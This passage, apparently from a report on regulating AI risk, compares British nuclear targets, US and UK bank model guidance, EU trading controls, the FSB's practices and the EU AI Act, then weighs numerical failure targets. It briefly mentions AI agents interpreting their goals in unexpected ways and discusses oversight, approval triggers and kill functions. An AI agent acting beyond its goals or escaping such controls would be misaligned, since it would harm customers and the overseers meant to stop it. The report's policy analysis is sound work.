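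Britain's nuclear regulator sets numerical targets for the plant as a whole in its safety assessment principles. The risk of an accident that eventually kills 100 or more people should be below one in 100,000 a year, and the objective is one in 10 million. Inspectors use these figures to guide their judgement, not as legal limits. Under the same principles, the claimed rate of common-cause failure should generally be no lower than one per 100,000 demands, however many duplicate channels a system has.

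Together, these figures restrict how much a plant can depend on one protection system. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once a year and would kill 100 people if protection failed. With the best reliability claim the principles normally allow, a single system would reduce the risk to one in 100,000 a year, 100 times the objective, so the operator would need a second, different kind of protection. An AI could be part of such a plant, but only where the plant would stay safe if the AI were wrong.

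### Bank models

From 2011, US banks followed a document known as SR 11-7, which told them how to test and control their models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) asks for three kinds of evidence that a model works:

- experts review its design, assumptions and data;
- the bank compares its outputs with what actually happened;
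- the bank keeps monitoring it as customers and markets change.

Banks generally validate a model before first using it, though a bank with an urgent need can use it before validation under tighter limits. In its guidance, the Federal Reserve also advises banks to consider models together, because shared data or assumptions can make several go wrong at once. It does not ask banks to estimate how often such common-cause failures happen. Each bank sets its own performance thresholds.

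The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices. The guidance excludes simple rule-based software, so it probably would not have covered Knight Capital's order router. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which regulates national banks, withdraws the agency's 2011 guidance and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. It also announces plans to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

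As a result, ordinary credit-scoring models had detailed guidance, but AI agents able to move money had none of their own. In November, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for bank examiners. (The title is the US government's new term for AI.) According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, examiners look at what a system may do, what happens if it is wrong, what safeguards it has, who is accountable, how the bank would recover, and how the bank knows its controls still work.

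The OCC's framework grades uses by their consequences and autonomy, which suits tail risk better than grading them by accuracy. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) cites the OCC's example of a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The highest of the four tiers covers systems that act partly or fully on their own and could do great harm to customers or finances. The OCC prescribes no scoring formula and no fixed controls for any tier.

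The OCC also recognises that testing a model once may not be enough. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a model's answers can vary between runs, and that a supplier's update or a new prompt can change a system's behaviour. But the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

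*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that US regulators were already asking banks in private how they limit and monitor AI agents, whether they can trace an agent's decisions, and how they would shut one down. These questions are about controlling a failure once it has begun, and a bank can produce evidence of that control by running a drill.

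The UK's equivalent has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, expects them to classify models by risk, validate them independently and make a named senior manager responsible. It applies the same principles to AI models and sets no failure rate for them either.

### Trading programs

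Trading rules are more concrete, because they focus on stopping bad orders. A US rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule. These duties apply whether an order comes from a person or a neural network.

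European Union rules require a firm to test a trading algorithm before using it, keep the test system separate from the live one, and have a kill function. The firm must review its algorithms every year and check that its systems can handle twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months.

That doubling is a rough safety margin, and how much it protects depends on the tail of the distribution of daily volume. A volume as high as the six-month peak should occur on about one trading day in 125. If days twice that busy are a tenth as common, trading should exceed the tested volume about once in 1,250 trading days, or five years. If they are half as common, it should do so about once a year. The rule sets the size of the test but not the acceptable probability of exceeding it. The test also covers only the firm's own systems, so it cannot reveal whether many firms' agents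 would react alike, which is the danger that worries the Bank of England.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In June 2026, it opened a consultation on 12 practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms that use AI. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) devotes four practices to how a firm governs AI overall, six to individual uses, and two to cybersecurity and outside suppliers. Before and during use, a firm should assess how important and risky each application is, test and monitor it accordingly, and arrange suitable human oversight.

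The FSB calls the practices a menu, so smaller firms can choose just the ones relevant to them. The practices are neither binding nor an international standard. The FSB (2026) said in its announcement that it had not developed them for the recent risks from the most advanced models, though some would help with those risks.

The June draft proposed fixed boundaries for AI agents and human approval of risky actions, such as payments above a threshold, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. A firm would also need a limit on total payments, as with trading programs.

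The FSB strengthened this part in the final version, published on 15 October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear triggers for when an agent must ask for approval, and that closer human oversight is critical for riskier uses. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version instead warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways and that new tools or prompts can change what they do, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). This correction is sound, because a good track record is weaker evidence for an agent than for an employee when the supplier has recently replaced the agent's model.

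### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act partly covers all three sectors. Its duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and safety components in the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. Fraud detection is exempt from the credit category, and the list of high-risk uses does not include trading. The duties generally do not apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly.

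The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy and make the system suitably robust against errors and faults, for instance with a backup. Someone must be able to oversee the system and stop it.

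The Act comes closer to requiring a number than the bank guidance does. Providers must test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents a provider from choosing one that the system has already passed. But the provider still chooses the threshold, and a limit of one dangerous error in 100 could satisfy the wording if the provider can defend it as appropriate. Providers of credit scoring and electricity systems can usually certify their own compliance, with no outside body to challenge the threshold.

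Once a system is in use, the provider must collect data on its performance and report serious incidents. Reports are normally due within 15 days, but within 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

### The requirements compared

| Sector | Evidence before use | Evidence after use | Treatment of rare severe events |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | Equivalence to an earlier device, often without a patient trial | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions; tests under any authorised change plan | Manufacturer's risk analysis; no set failure rate |
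| NHS software in England | Safety cases from the manufacturer and the NHS organisation | Updated hazard logs and safety cases | Grid of severity and likelihood, with likelihood in words |
| North American grid | Studies showing that the grid survives listed losses | Reports of large power cuts and loss of monitoring | Planners study extreme events, but the grid need not survive them |
| British nuclear plants | Full safety case for the plant | Inspections and periodic safety reviews | Numerical targets for the plant and a general cap on reliability claims |
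| US banks | Review and validation of conventional models; examiners' judgement for AI agents | Comparison with outcomes; monitoring | More control where consequences are worse; no set failure rate |
| EU trading firms | Tests of algorithms and order limits | Live monitoring and a yearly review | Kill function; test at twice the recent peak volume |
| EU high-risk AI (from 2027 and 2028) | Risk management and tests against thresholds chosen in advance | Monitoring and incident reports | Provider judges whether residual risk is acceptable |

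### Should regulators set a number?

Supporters of numerical targets can point to aviation, where a limit on catastrophic failures has shaped aircraft design for decades. A number exposes disagreements hidden by phrases like "very low", such as whether one death in ten years qualifies. It also lets a regulator add up a product's risk across all its users, and it stops a developer from relaxing the standard after seeing the results.

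The main objection is that no manufacturer can show by testing before sale that its product meets a very strict limit. If a regulator allowed an AI prescriber used 100 million times a year to cause at most one death a year, the manufacturer would need, by the rule of three, 300 million uses without a death, or three years of nationwide use. Requiring that record before sale would either keep the product off the market or encourage the manufacturer to calculate the figure from assumptions, as the Therac-25's maker did.

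A target also covers only the hazards that someone thought to include, so aviation's strict limit did not prevent the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The average risk can also meet the target while a small group of patients bears most of it.

These objections are strong against a single strict target for every AI product, but much weaker against numerical requirements that match the available evidence. British nuclear practice sets a target for the whole plant and limits the reliability the operator can claim for any one system. A medical regulator could similarly refuse to credit an AI with a lower failure rate than its test record supports. A manufacturer whose AI had handled 3,000 test cases without a failure could then claim a failure rate of one in 1,000, and would need other safeguards to provide the rest of the protection.

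A regulator could also let a product's use expand as its clean record grows. By the rule of three, if a product with a clean record doubles its total use, the added uses should produce at most about three failures. A product that began with 3,000 supervised orders and doubled its total after each clean stage would reach three million orders in ten doublings. If three failures were too many, the regulator could let the total grow by a third each time, which would reduce the expected number to at most one. The rule's usual conditions would still apply, including restarting the count after a major update.

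Expanding an AI system's use in stages helps much less on a power grid or in a market than it does with a dosing tool. A dosing tool harms one patient at a time, so staff can stop using it after the first case, but the first failure of a controller that runs a whole region's generators could cause the blackout that the regulator wanted to prevent.
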